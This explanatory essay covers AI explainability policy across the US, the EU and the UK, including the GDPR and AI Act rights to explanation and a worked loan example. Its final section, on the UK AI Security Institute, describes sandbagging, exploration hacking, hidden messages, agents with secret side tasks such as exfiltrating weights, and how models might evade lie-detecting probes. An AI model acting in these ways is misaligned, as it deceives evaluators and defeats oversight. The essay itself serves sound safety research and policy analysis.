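That autumn, federal agencies began to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The change followed an executive order of 29 September titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Friesen (2024) cites in *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA page updated in November 2026. NIST renamed its main page on AI the day after the order. The page, now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), still lists the risk management framework. The new term covers the same technologies, so even a simple loan model at a bank is now "super intelligence" for official purposes.

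American bank supervision may be a better guide to how much weight explainability carries in practice. In autumn 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. The framework has sixteen components, among them testing, human oversight, privacy and cybersecurity (OCC, 2026). None has explainability in its title, although examiners might consider explanations under "Documentation & Auditability" or "Reporting & Transparency".

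The regulator suggests matching controls to the damage a failure could do. A simple program that can initiate payments may need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach limits what a system can do without requiring anyone to understand how it works. The guidance applies mainly to generative systems and agents, while separate guidance covers conventional models such as a credit-scoring network. Its omission of explainability is therefore weak evidence that regulators have dropped explainability from lending, and credit laws still require lenders to give reasons for a refusal.

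### How the policies compare

Nannini and colleagues reviewed how the EU, US and UK treated explainability up to early 2023. They searched the websites of governments and their agencies for communications, reports, regulations and standards published from 2018 onwards, and used the latest version of each. They left out documents in which an "explanation" meant one person justifying business conduct to another. They compared the remaining documents by theme and checked them against research on explainable AI. They chose documents partly for relevance, so another team might have made a different selection. Many of the most important documents were still drafts.

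A review of AI policy in the EU, US and UK found that the EU had put the most effort into legislation but had no clear requirement to explain AI systems to the people who use them. The US had led on research, while its policies mostly promoted innovation. For example, a 2020 White House guidance document mentioned interpretability as an aid to oversight but proposed to achieve it through impact analysis, public consultation and risk assessment rather than technical methods of explanation. The UK had concentrated on advice to industry, including workbooks and workshops. All three governments treated explainability more as a way to manage risk than as a way to give users power over decisions.

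Nannini and colleagues also found poor coordination inside institutions. The engineering association IEEE had one working group drafting a guide to explainable AI and another drafting a standard for it. NIST's own framework made little use of the detailed work in its two 2021 reports. The criticism of NIST's framework is fair, since the framework gives explainability less than a page, but the Playbook's tests of explanations partly make up for this.

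Nannini and colleagues conclude that policymakers were writing as if explainability were a solved problem. Their most practical objection is that developers who want to comply may not be able to. Explanation methods are specific to particular kinds of data, task and model, and most research deals with deep learning, while many organisations still rely on older techniques. Existing methods also often misrepresent the model, break down under small changes to the input or disagree with each other.

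Some of this is now out of date. In 2024 the EU made the AI Act, one of the drafts they reviewed, binding law. The European Commission withdrew another draft, on liability for harm done by AI, in 2025. The UK added its 2023 principle. In the US, NIST published a supplement on generative AI in July 2024, but Congress never passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which would have made companies tell people which features contributed to a decision about them. The finding that American policy offers users little is therefore still more accurate than the finding about Europe.

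### Whether the principles are too vague

The OECD, the European expert group, NIST and the UK government all arrived at similar lists of principles within about four years. That is an achievement, and a shared regulatory vocabulary helps companies that operate in several countries. But the principles spread easily partly because they require so little. None of the four lists specifies a level of understanding that users must reach or a maximum error rate for explanations.

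Nannini and colleagues warn that this leaves room for "ethics-washing", in which an organisation adopts the language of ethics without changing much. A bank could explain its lending model in general, flattering terms without telling refused applicants what to do differently, and a regulator would struggle to show that the explanation was inadequate.

The vagueness also makes the principles hard to use for directing research. DARPA's call for proposals specified the users, the jobs they had to do and how the agency would test the results. A research manager with only NIST's seven characteristics to go on could justify a probe, a survey of borrowers or a better model card equally well. The principles provide no way to rank these projects or to decide that one has failed.

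These principles and frameworks also come with little funding. The OECD principles encourage governments to consider long-term investment in research on trustworthy AI, but specify no amount. NIST's framework, written for organisations that build and use AI systems, includes no grants. DARPA, by contrast, backed XAI with tens of millions of dollars. Civilian funders sometimes pay for explainability by name. The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme financed a project called Natural Language for Explainable AI, which helped pay for the review by Nannini and colleagues. However, that money came from a research budget with its own rules, not from the ethics guidelines.

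Defenders of the principles reply that no single standard could work, because the right explanation depends on who needs it and why. Phillips and colleagues illustrate this with a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It does not explain why forecasters expect a tornado, so by some measures it is a poor explanation, but a longer one might lead to deaths. An engineer debugging the forecasting software needs pages of technical detail. Phillips and colleagues add that considering context makes explanations easier to measure, because it narrows what a good one has to achieve. Nannini and colleagues accept much of this. They too regard explanation as contextual, and they want policies flexible enough to change with the research.

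The defenders are right that a universal threshold would be a mistake, but if anything, their argument supports setting thresholds within a particular context. For a refused loan, a regulator knows the audience and purpose of the explanation. It could require that most applicants can identify what they would need to change, and that making the change alters the decision. Researchers can test both requirements. NIST already writes supplements, called profiles, that adapt its framework to particular technologies and industries, and a profile for consumer lending could set a pass mark for each test.

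## Interpretability as a legal duty in the European Union

NIST and the OECD encourage organisations to explain their AI systems. EU law goes further by giving some people a right to an explanation, which they can enforce in court. A European bank that lets a model refuse loans has to explain the refusals, even if doing so doesn't increase trust in the bank.

The argument for this duty starts from what people need to do with the information. A borrower who is refused a loan and does not know which facts the bank considered cannot correct a wrong one, spot discrimination or argue that the bank should have weighed them differently. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), adds that companies are less likely to use discriminatory criteria if they may have to disclose them. Bank staff need information too, because a loan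 officer who has to check a model's scores but cannot tell what they mean will probably either approve whatever the model recommends or ignore it. On this view, an explanation succeeds if it helps someone use, contest or override a decision, even if it adds nothing to the science of neural networks.

Two laws create most of these duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to the processing of personal data, whether or not AI is involved. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mainly as products, as other EU laws regulate lifts and toys. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it does not help the operators DARPA had in mind. It also exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the research exemption.

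### Data protection law and the right to ask why

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

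Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached only in its preamble, which is not binding.

Because the rule covered only decisions made solely by machine, companies could also avoid it by putting an employee at the end of the process. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, partly limited this option in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A credit agency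 therefore can't avoid the rule just because its customers make the final choice. The rule may still not apply to a bank whose loan officers actually weigh each file.

### A refused phone contract

The leading case on explanation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused a customer, CK, a mobile contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

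The agency had given CK only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. CK tried to have the ruling enforced, but Vienna's city council refused, saying the agency had met its duty, although the agency had given her nothing new. CK then took the council to court.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list was long:

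- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account

The Vienna court wanted that check because the information CK had received showed very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal showed someone who could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. It reasoned that the right to information would be useless if a company could give any account it liked, and asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

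In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of how an automated decision-making system works and of the result it produced for them. The company using the system must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and in plain language, even if the system is complex. A formula or a description of every step does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

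The judgment requires that the person be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also understand how the company used those data. The press release isn't binding, but the addition seems right, since listing a mechanism's inputs would hardly explain how it works.

The words "actually applied" matter most for interpretability because they amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. The agency's claim of equal weighting did not match the result, and the Court held that the agency had to explain the difference. Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment suggests that a bank would run the same risk if it sent applicants a language model's written reasons.

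Yet the Court did not require anyone to study a model's internals. A company can produce a counterfactual by changing the application and running the model again, and the result will be a true but limited account of that model. Explanation is harder when the model is a neural network whose developers cannot state the principles it applies. Since complexity does not excuse a failure to explain, one could argue that a company should not use such a network for these decisions. The Court did not go that far, and the expert in the case thought the agency could write its scoring method as a formula.

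### Trade secrets

The agency's main defence had been trade secrecy. The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austria had a law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules this out, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance for every case.

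Companies therefore no longer judge their own claims to secrecy, but customers may still not see the formula. The Court did not adopt the expert's list and left the Vienna court to decide what CK should receive. An applicant who doubts an explanation will often have to rely on the authority to check it. This is worse for the applicant than checking it directly, but giving CK other people's scores would have created a privacy problem.

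### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of these duties in July 2026, so a lender's duties for high-risk systems do not begin before December 2027.

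Under Article 13, as given on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, the conditions that could reduce that accuracy, and known risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and include information that helps the deployer interpret that output.

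Article 14 is about the people who supervise the system while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what a provider has to enable them to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly, given the tools and methods available
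- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The duty on automation bias is weak, because a loan officer can be aware of the tendency to over-rely on a model and still approve everything it recommends. Article 14 does not require testing whether supervisors know when to overrule the system, which is something DARPA's studies tried to measure.

Annex IV of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that a provider must prepare before selling a high-risk system. It covers the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise, and the technical measures that deployers will need to interpret its output. This documentation is for the authorities, while a deployer such as a bank gets the instructions for use. Annex IV gives a loan applicant no right to see anything.

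Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes that the Commission's original proposal gave individuals no rights or remedies of this kind.

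Article 86 covers decisions in which a person took part, such as a loan officer's decision to follow a model's score. It does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. BEUC interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR requires an explanation.

How much a deployer has to reveal under Article 86 is open to argument. BEUC wants explanations that let consumers detect breaches of the Act, such as biased training data or missing human oversight. It argues that the reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet case carries over because the AI Act uses the same wording as the GDPR. The wording is only partly the same. Both laws use the word "meaningful", but the GDPR refers to the logic of the processing, while Article 86 refers to the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could plausibly answer a request for an explanation by saying that its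 model produced a risk score, that the score did not meet the bank's threshold, and that income and existing debts were the main elements.

BEUC has a better argument based on the Act's purpose. The Act lets people complain to the national authorities that supervise AI products, but people can hardly complain if they have no idea what went wrong. BEUC has asked for official guidelines that would link the explanation to a complaint, encourage companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and require them to give reasons for refusing one. If guidelines prove insufficient, it wants legislators to clarify the law, which suggests that it doesn't consider the current text clear enough.

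The transparency duties in Article 50 are separate from these requirements. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and must add machine-readable marks to generated content, while deployers must disclose deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition. A bank could comply by telling a customer that its assistant is a chatbot, without explaining why it refused the customer a loan.

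### Whether Article 13 requires real interpretability

On one reading of Article 13, thorough instructions are not enough to comply, and a provider that sells a network nobody can interpret has sold a defective product. The duty to make a system sufficiently transparent applies to its design and is in a separate paragraph from the duty to write instructions. If instructions were enough, the design duty would add nothing. Article 14 supports this reading because it requires that supervisors be able to interpret the output correctly while the system is in use. The Digital Omnibus also describes a lack of transparency as one of the risks inherent to AI systems that the high-risk rules address.

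The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, gives this reading some practical support. It lists explainability techniques as contributing to transparent operation under Article 13 and directly supplying the information needed to explain an output. But it presents them as engineering practices that can help a provider comply, not as legal requirements.

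The opposite reading rests on the fact that deployers have to be able to interpret the system's output, which a loan officer can do without interpreting the network. If the instructions explain what a score of 540 implies about the risk of default, the officer knows how to use it. This sense of "interpret" is close to NIST's definition of interpretability. The qualifications in the text also support this reading. Providers owe an "appropriate" type and degree of transparency, they describe explanation features only where applicable, and supervisors work with whatever interpretation tools are available. Drafters who wanted to ban opaque models would probably have left these qualifications out.

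The second reading seems stronger on whether the law requires examining the network's internals, but even on that reading, Article 13 requires more than paperwork. Suppose a model gives reliable scores for salaried workers and erratic ones for the self-employed, and nothing on the screen distinguishes the two. A sentence in the instructions might not be enough for an officer to use a particular score appropriately. The provider might need to build a warning into the system or show which inputs moved the score. Both are design changes that don't require explaining the network's internal computations.

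No court is likely to settle the question soon, because Article 13 does not yet apply.

### The loan case, step by step

If a software company sells a bank a neural network that scores loan applications, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

The provider first writes the technical documentation, which mostly describes the developers' choices, such as the architecture, the training data and the aim of predicting default within two years. One requirement in Annex IV comes closer to making the provider examine the network's internals, because the documentation must describe "the relevance of the different parameters". This requirement makes more sense if "parameters" means inputs or groups of settings than if it means individual internal weights, because no provider could describe the relevance of every weight in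 a large network. If it means inputs such as income and debt, the provider could comply by ranking them while treating the model as a black box.

The provider also writes the bank's instructions, which should explain what the score predicts, how accurate it is, and where it becomes unreliable. If the training data contained few people with seasonal incomes, the instructions should state that the score may be unreliable for applicants like the fisherman. Where appropriate, they must also report how well the model performs for particular groups. The provider can do all of this by testing the model's inputs and outputs.

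The bank must then follow the instructions, assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. A loan officer has to understand what a score of 540 means, recognise an application the model cannot judge, and be free to overrule the score. An officer whose manager questions every override has little of that freedom, and no method of explaining the score would restore it.

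An applicant who is refused a loan can ask the bank for reasons. If the decision was fully automated, the GDPR requires the bank to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If an officer decided on the basis of the model's score, the applicant would rely on Article 86 of the AI Act once it takes practical effect. For consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 also gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and to a human review. Member states were to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

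A good answer might explain that the bank used the applicant's income, debts and repayment record, that debt payments took up 45% of income, and that the model would have approved the same application at 38%. The bank can find that threshold by rerunning the application with smaller debts, even if the provider refuses to share the network's internals.

Such an answer can mislead because several different changes might each have reversed the refusal. If a different home address would also have led to approval, a bank that mentioned only debt would be telling the truth but hiding the more troubling fact. The Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR as covering all relevant information about the procedure, so leaving out the address would be hard to defend. But an applicant who doesn't know that the address mattered is unlikely to complain, and the authority would have to run its own tests to find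 out.

No step in this process clearly requires the provider or the bank to look inside the network, though doing so could help investigate bias. An auditor who tested only outputs would have missed the race-linked information that Tripathy and Buckmann found inside their mortgage model.

Privacy law complicates such audits because training a probe to detect ethnicity or religion usually requires data labelled with those attributes. The Digital Omnibus eased this problem by also allowing deployers, and providers of other AI systems, to process such data to detect and correct bias. The conditions are strict and include showing that other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. Tripathy and Buckmann used synthetic applications. For other AI systems, the permission expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

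### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

If the scoring product is built on a large language model, the company that trained that model has duties too. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give companies that build on the models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations. It does not require them to inform the refused applicant. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation.

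Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which tries to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

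Interpretability is not on that list, and the Act currently leaves developers free to choose other methods. The reference to the state of the art could make it a requirement later, if regulators came to see tests of a model's internals as the normal way to look for deception. A developer that relied only on conversations with the model would then struggle to show that its evaluation was up to date.

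The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such codes as voluntary tools to help companies comply with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter is mainly about documentation, and a developer could complete it without knowing how its model reaches an answer.

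The safety and security chapter, which is for developers of models with systemic risk, comes closer to interpretability in its modern sense. It lists a lack of explainability or transparency among the features that may contribute to a model's risk. Its examples of emerging safety measures include transparency into a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. It suggests evaluation methods that mostly examine what a model does, such as benchmarks, red-teaming (organised attempts to make the model misbehave) and studies of how much the model helps people carry out harmful tasks.

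A company that signs the Code therefore commits to rigorous evaluation, with interpretability as one possible means. It could honour the Code without doing any mechanistic interpretability, because the Code does not require it to reverse-engineer its model, train probes on it or reach any stated level of understanding. Leaving the method open is probably sensible for a legal text, since a compulsory method could become obsolete within a year.

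### What applies in December 2026

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the supporting standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The legislators argued that keeping the original date of 2 August 2026 would have raised costs too much. The rest of the Act mostly kept to its timetable.

| Duty | What it involves | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
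| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Explaining automated decisions and allowing people to contest them | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Documenting general-purpose models; evaluating those with systemic risk | In force since August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosing that something is AI | In force since August 2026; generative systems already on sale had until 2 December to add marks |
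| AI Act, Article 86 | Explaining individual decisions based on high-risk systems | Formally in force since August 2026; practical effect doubtful |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 and Annex IV | Transparency, human oversight and documentation of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026, after the developers' duties took effect, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

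*Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), told readers that the right to explanation in Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not move that date, but the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those the EU postponed.

If a high-risk system reaches the market before the high-risk rules apply, the Act binds the companies that make and use it only if its design later changes significantly. Every credit-scoring model now in use falls into this group. Read literally, this means no private bank yet owes anyone an explanation under Article 86. An applicant refused a loan today would do better to rely on the GDPR or the consumer credit rules.

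This exemption could last well beyond 2027. It covers later copies of the same type and model, so a bank could buy an unchanged scoring product in 2029 and still be outside the high-risk rules. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no deadline. Lenders do retrain their models as the economy changes, and it is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change in design. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advises companies to keep preparing despite the delay and to study the Commission's draft guidance on which systems are high-risk.

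CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing the technical standards, which are meant to turn phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" into criteria an engineer can check. Once they publish a standard, the Commission reviews it and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a cited standard, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

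To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided in October 2025 that a standard could skip its final vote if the earlier public consultation went well. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. If a standard skips the vote, comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version, so the first standards may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

By July 2026 the committee had published its standard on quality management, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The standards on transparency and human oversight, which matter most for Articles 13 and 14, were still in development. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives September 2026 as the date of the German edition of the draft on human oversight.

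Neither draft is likely to settle what a bank owes a refused applicant. Both are mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service, and neither is specific to a sector, as DIN notes for the draft on oversight and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* notes for the draft on transparency. A general standard can require a provider to test whether deployers understand an output, but it is less likely to specify how many loan officers must interpret a credit score correctly or how closely an explanation must match the model. Until the Commission cites a standard on transparency, providers and the authorities that check them will have to decide for themselves how much transparency is enough.

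## Interpretability as safety research at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes seriously the possibility that a model behaves well only because it has noticed that someone is testing it. The EU's rules on lending models guard against bias and error but do not cover this possibility. The British government set up AISI in November 2023 to do research, and it tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before and after release. AISI does not regulate anyone, and it leaves the UK's principle of "appropriate transparency and explainability" to the regulators. Its evaluators have limited time to understand a new model before they have to tell policymakers and the developer how dangerous it could be.

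### Testing a model that may be hiding something

An evaluator usually sets a model tasks and scores the answers. By 2025 AISI had built more than 80 automated evaluations of hacking skills alone, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*. A model that cannot find a security flaw fails these tests. A model that could find the flaw but holds back also fails, and the two scores look the same. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and the agenda describes three forms of it:

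- The model misbehaves so rarely that a limited number of tests will probably miss it.
- The model misbehaves only when it sees evidence that the date is later than any pre-release test would be.
- The model recognises a test and does worse on purpose.

More testing helps detect rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model sabotages one coding task in every 10,000. A company that gives it a million tasks a day would get about 100 sabotaged tasks daily, but an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). If the evaluator runs 30,000 tasks, that chance falls to about 5%. But repetition won't expose a model that waits for a date or recognises the test, unless evaluators can disguise the test.

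The main argument for examining a model's internal activity is that good test results cannot distinguish a safe model from a deceptive one, since an evaluator would expect them from both. But a deceptive model has to keep track of the fact that it is being tested, or of the true answer it is withholding. If that information shows up in its internal activity, finding it gives the evaluator evidence that the model's behaviour could not provide.

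Detecting deception from a model's internals depends on deception having a consistent internal sign, and AISI treats whether it does as an open question. A model might deceive without any distinctive sign, or with a different one each time.

Some safety researchers prefer not to rely on reading a model's intentions. They assume that the model may be hostile and restrict what it can do, for example by having a second model check its work. AISI's Control team, which works on this approach, has sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It argues that a hypothetical AI agent could work inside an AI company without leaking sensitive data. The argument depends on three claims: a red team playing the attacker has drawn out the agent's real ability to steal data, the safeguards work at least as well in use as in testing, and the developer predicted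 the risk cautiously from the test results.

None of these claims is about the agent's internals. But the first is false if the agent held back during red-teaming, so control is still somewhat vulnerable to sandbagging.

### Interpretability in the 2025 research agenda

AISI's agenda has sections on hacking, crime, human influence, control, alignment and several other subjects, but none on interpretability. Methods for examining a model's internals appear in the other sections, wherever a team has a use for them.

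One use of interpretability is to counter sandbagging. AISI is investigating probes that detect deception or classify statements as true or false, because they may require fewer resources or work better than other methods. It is also investigating black-box alternatives, which include detecting lies from a model's answers alone, applying ideas from game theory, and monitoring the model's written chain of thought for signs that it has recognised a test. AISI calls it "essential" to compare white-box, black-box and intermediate "grey-box" methods, since it expects each to have advantages in different situations.

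Black-box methods are further along because a tester can read a chain of thought without any training in neural networks. But AISI wants to be ready in case future models do most of their reasoning internally, without writing it down, or hide messages in innocent-looking text. A probe does not depend on written reasoning, although an outside tester can use one only if the developer gives access to the model's internals.

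AISI's Control team expects to try probes as monitors. It has built test environments called ControlArena, which closely imitate the code and infrastructure of leading AI developers. An agent in one of these environments has a legitimate main task and a secret side task, such as copying a model's weights out of the company or sabotaging safety research, and the safeguards have to detect the side task. A probe would succeed if it detected side tasks that other monitors miss, without flagging legitimate work. The team also mentions steering a model's internal activity as a possible way to stop AI systems from colluding.

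The researchers who work on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend, want to use interpretability for a more theoretical purpose, which is to show that an AI system is honest. The Alignment Team at the AI Security Institute explained why in a post the day after the agenda came out. The team starts with honesty because a deceptive system could hide its other faults, while an honest one could help with the rest of the research without sabotaging it. The team hopes to prove that training will produce an honest system, given enough good data, time and computing capacity. It thinks that experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence of safety, and that full mathematical verification may be too hard.

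Its main example is debate, a training game for AI systems in which the best way to win is supposed to be giving honest and accurate answers. A developer who wanted others to trust a system trained this way would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the system plays it well.
3. The system will behave similarly after release.
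4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The fourth claim is harder to establish than it looks. Learning theory might guarantee that a system answers correctly in all but a small fraction ε of cases, but it usually treats those failures as random. An advanced system that could choose when to fail might do so when failure would cause the most damage.

Interpretability could help rule out what AISI calls exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training never rewards them. AISI thinks that ruling this out probably requires some understanding of the model's internals. Its Alignment Team describes mechanistic interpretability as a popular route to that understanding but considers it unclear whether the method will scale to advanced models. The team is more hopeful about learning theory, particularly singular learning theory,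 a branch that stays closer to real neural networks.

AISI's interest in interpretability is narrower than the argument from deception might suggest. It wants answers to particular questions within a larger safety argument, and would presumably accept another method that answered them better.

AISI also has a Model Transparency team, which studies white-box methods for finding out what a model may be concealing. "Transparency" here means insight into the model, not the legal duty to provide information. In a 2025 AISI test, one group of researchers trained models to underperform on purpose, and a second group, using a range of detection methods, could not reliably tell them from ordinary models.

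### A lie detector built from a probe

The Alignment Project, a grant fund that AISI runs, publishes a list of research problems it would like people to solve. UK AISI sorts the interpretability problems into four groups, beginning with lie detection. For an introduction to simple lie detectors it recommends work on linear probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, among others. A linear probe works like the linear lending model, with the numbers in the network's internal activity in place of income and debt. Researchers could build a basic lie detector as follows:

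1. Ask the model many simple factual questions twice, once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to lie. Keep the pairs in which it did as it was told.
2. Record the activity at one layer of the network while the model writes each answer. This gives a long list of numbers, a₁ to aₙ, for every answer.
3. Train the probe to find weights that give high scores to lies and low scores to true answers:

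   score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

4. Run the probe on ordinary conversations in which the model has no reason to lie, and set the alarm at a score that only 1% of those answers exceed.
5. Try the probe on lies of a different kind, which nobody told the model to tell. Researchers might put the model in charge of a simulated investment fund, for example, and see whether it conceals an illegal trade from its manager.

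The fifth step matters most because a probe that does well on further questions from the first step may have learned to detect an instruction to lie, which a model that lies unprompted would not need. The probe succeeds if it catches most of the unprompted lies while keeping false alarms at the level set in the fourth step.

Even then, the probe's value depends on how common lies are. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies, and the probe flags 95% of the lies and 1% of the honest answers. It will flag 95 lies and 999 honest answers, so fewer than one in ten flagged answers will be a lie. A company could not sensibly shut down a model every time the probe flagged an answer, but an evaluator could still learn a lot by comparing rates. If the probe flagged 1% of answers in ordinary conversation and 30% in tests of hacking skill, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect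 sandbagging, even without knowing which answers were dishonest.

It is also hard to know what the probe has detected. AISI asks whether researchers can separate an intention to deceive from related properties, such as whether a statement is true or how confident the model is in it. A model correcting a customer's mistake has to represent the customer's false belief without lying itself. If the training examples do not include cases like this, a probe could misclassify the model's representation of someone else's belief as the model's own belief.

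Using a lie detector may also make it less effective. If a developer trains a model to avoid triggering it, the model may become honest, or it may learn to lie in a way that the probe doesn't detect. AISI notes that a developer could do this by accident if information about which answers a monitor flagged leaks into training. A probe that works on today's models may also fail on more capable ones.

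The most ambitious question on AISI's list is whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that an advanced system would have to use to deceive anyone. A detector for such a mechanism would be much harder to evade than a probe trained on examples. If no such mechanism exists, evaluators will always have to worry about kinds of deception their examples left out.

AISI suggests several ways to make better use of imperfect detectors. Evaluators could question a model about a specific claim while a probe monitors its activity. The questions would identify what the model may be lying about, and the probe might still detect the lie when it is convincing. Combining several detectors might also work better than using one. AISI also wants to know whether more sophisticated deception is easier to detect from a model's internal activity, and whether training a model to keep a secret makes its deception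 easier to detect in this way. If so, evaluators would benefit, because the models best at fooling people in conversation would be the easiest to catch with white-box methods.

### Future models and changes to a model's internals

A second group of problems is about keeping interpretability useful as models change. Much of it concerns sparse autoencoders, the method that failed to find a feature for race in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment. AISI thinks resource-intensive new methods of this kind may greatly improve insight into neural networks, and asks whether researchers could get similar value with a fraction of the effort.

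Sparse autoencoders also have known faults. They are trained to describe the model's activity with as few features as possible, which can leave what AISI calls "holes". For example, if one feature responds to dogs and another to huskies, the autoencoder can use fewer features by leaving the dog feature off when a husky appears. A feature labelled "dog" would then miss huskies. Similarly, a feature labelled "deception" could miss the kind of lie an evaluator most needs to detect.

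Current methods may also fail on more capable models. People usually work out what a feature represents from the words that activate it, and this may not work if a model does much of its reasoning without words. A superhuman model may also use concepts that no person has. AISI proposes to test current methods on systems that already exceed human knowledge in one field, such as chess programs and models of biological data. Chess seems especially convenient because the program plays better than any person, but the rules and the result of each game are still clear.

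AISI also asks whether AI agents could do some of the work. Anthropic had already used agents to audit the behaviour of its Claude 4 models, and AISI would like to extend this to "interpretability agents" that find what inside a network is causing strange behaviour and correct it.

The third group covers interventions, in which researchers change a model's internal activity while it runs. Tripathy and Buckmann did this to push a mortgage model towards refusal. A safety evaluator who can identify the activity that goes with recognising a test might suppress it in the same way and see whether the model behaves worse.

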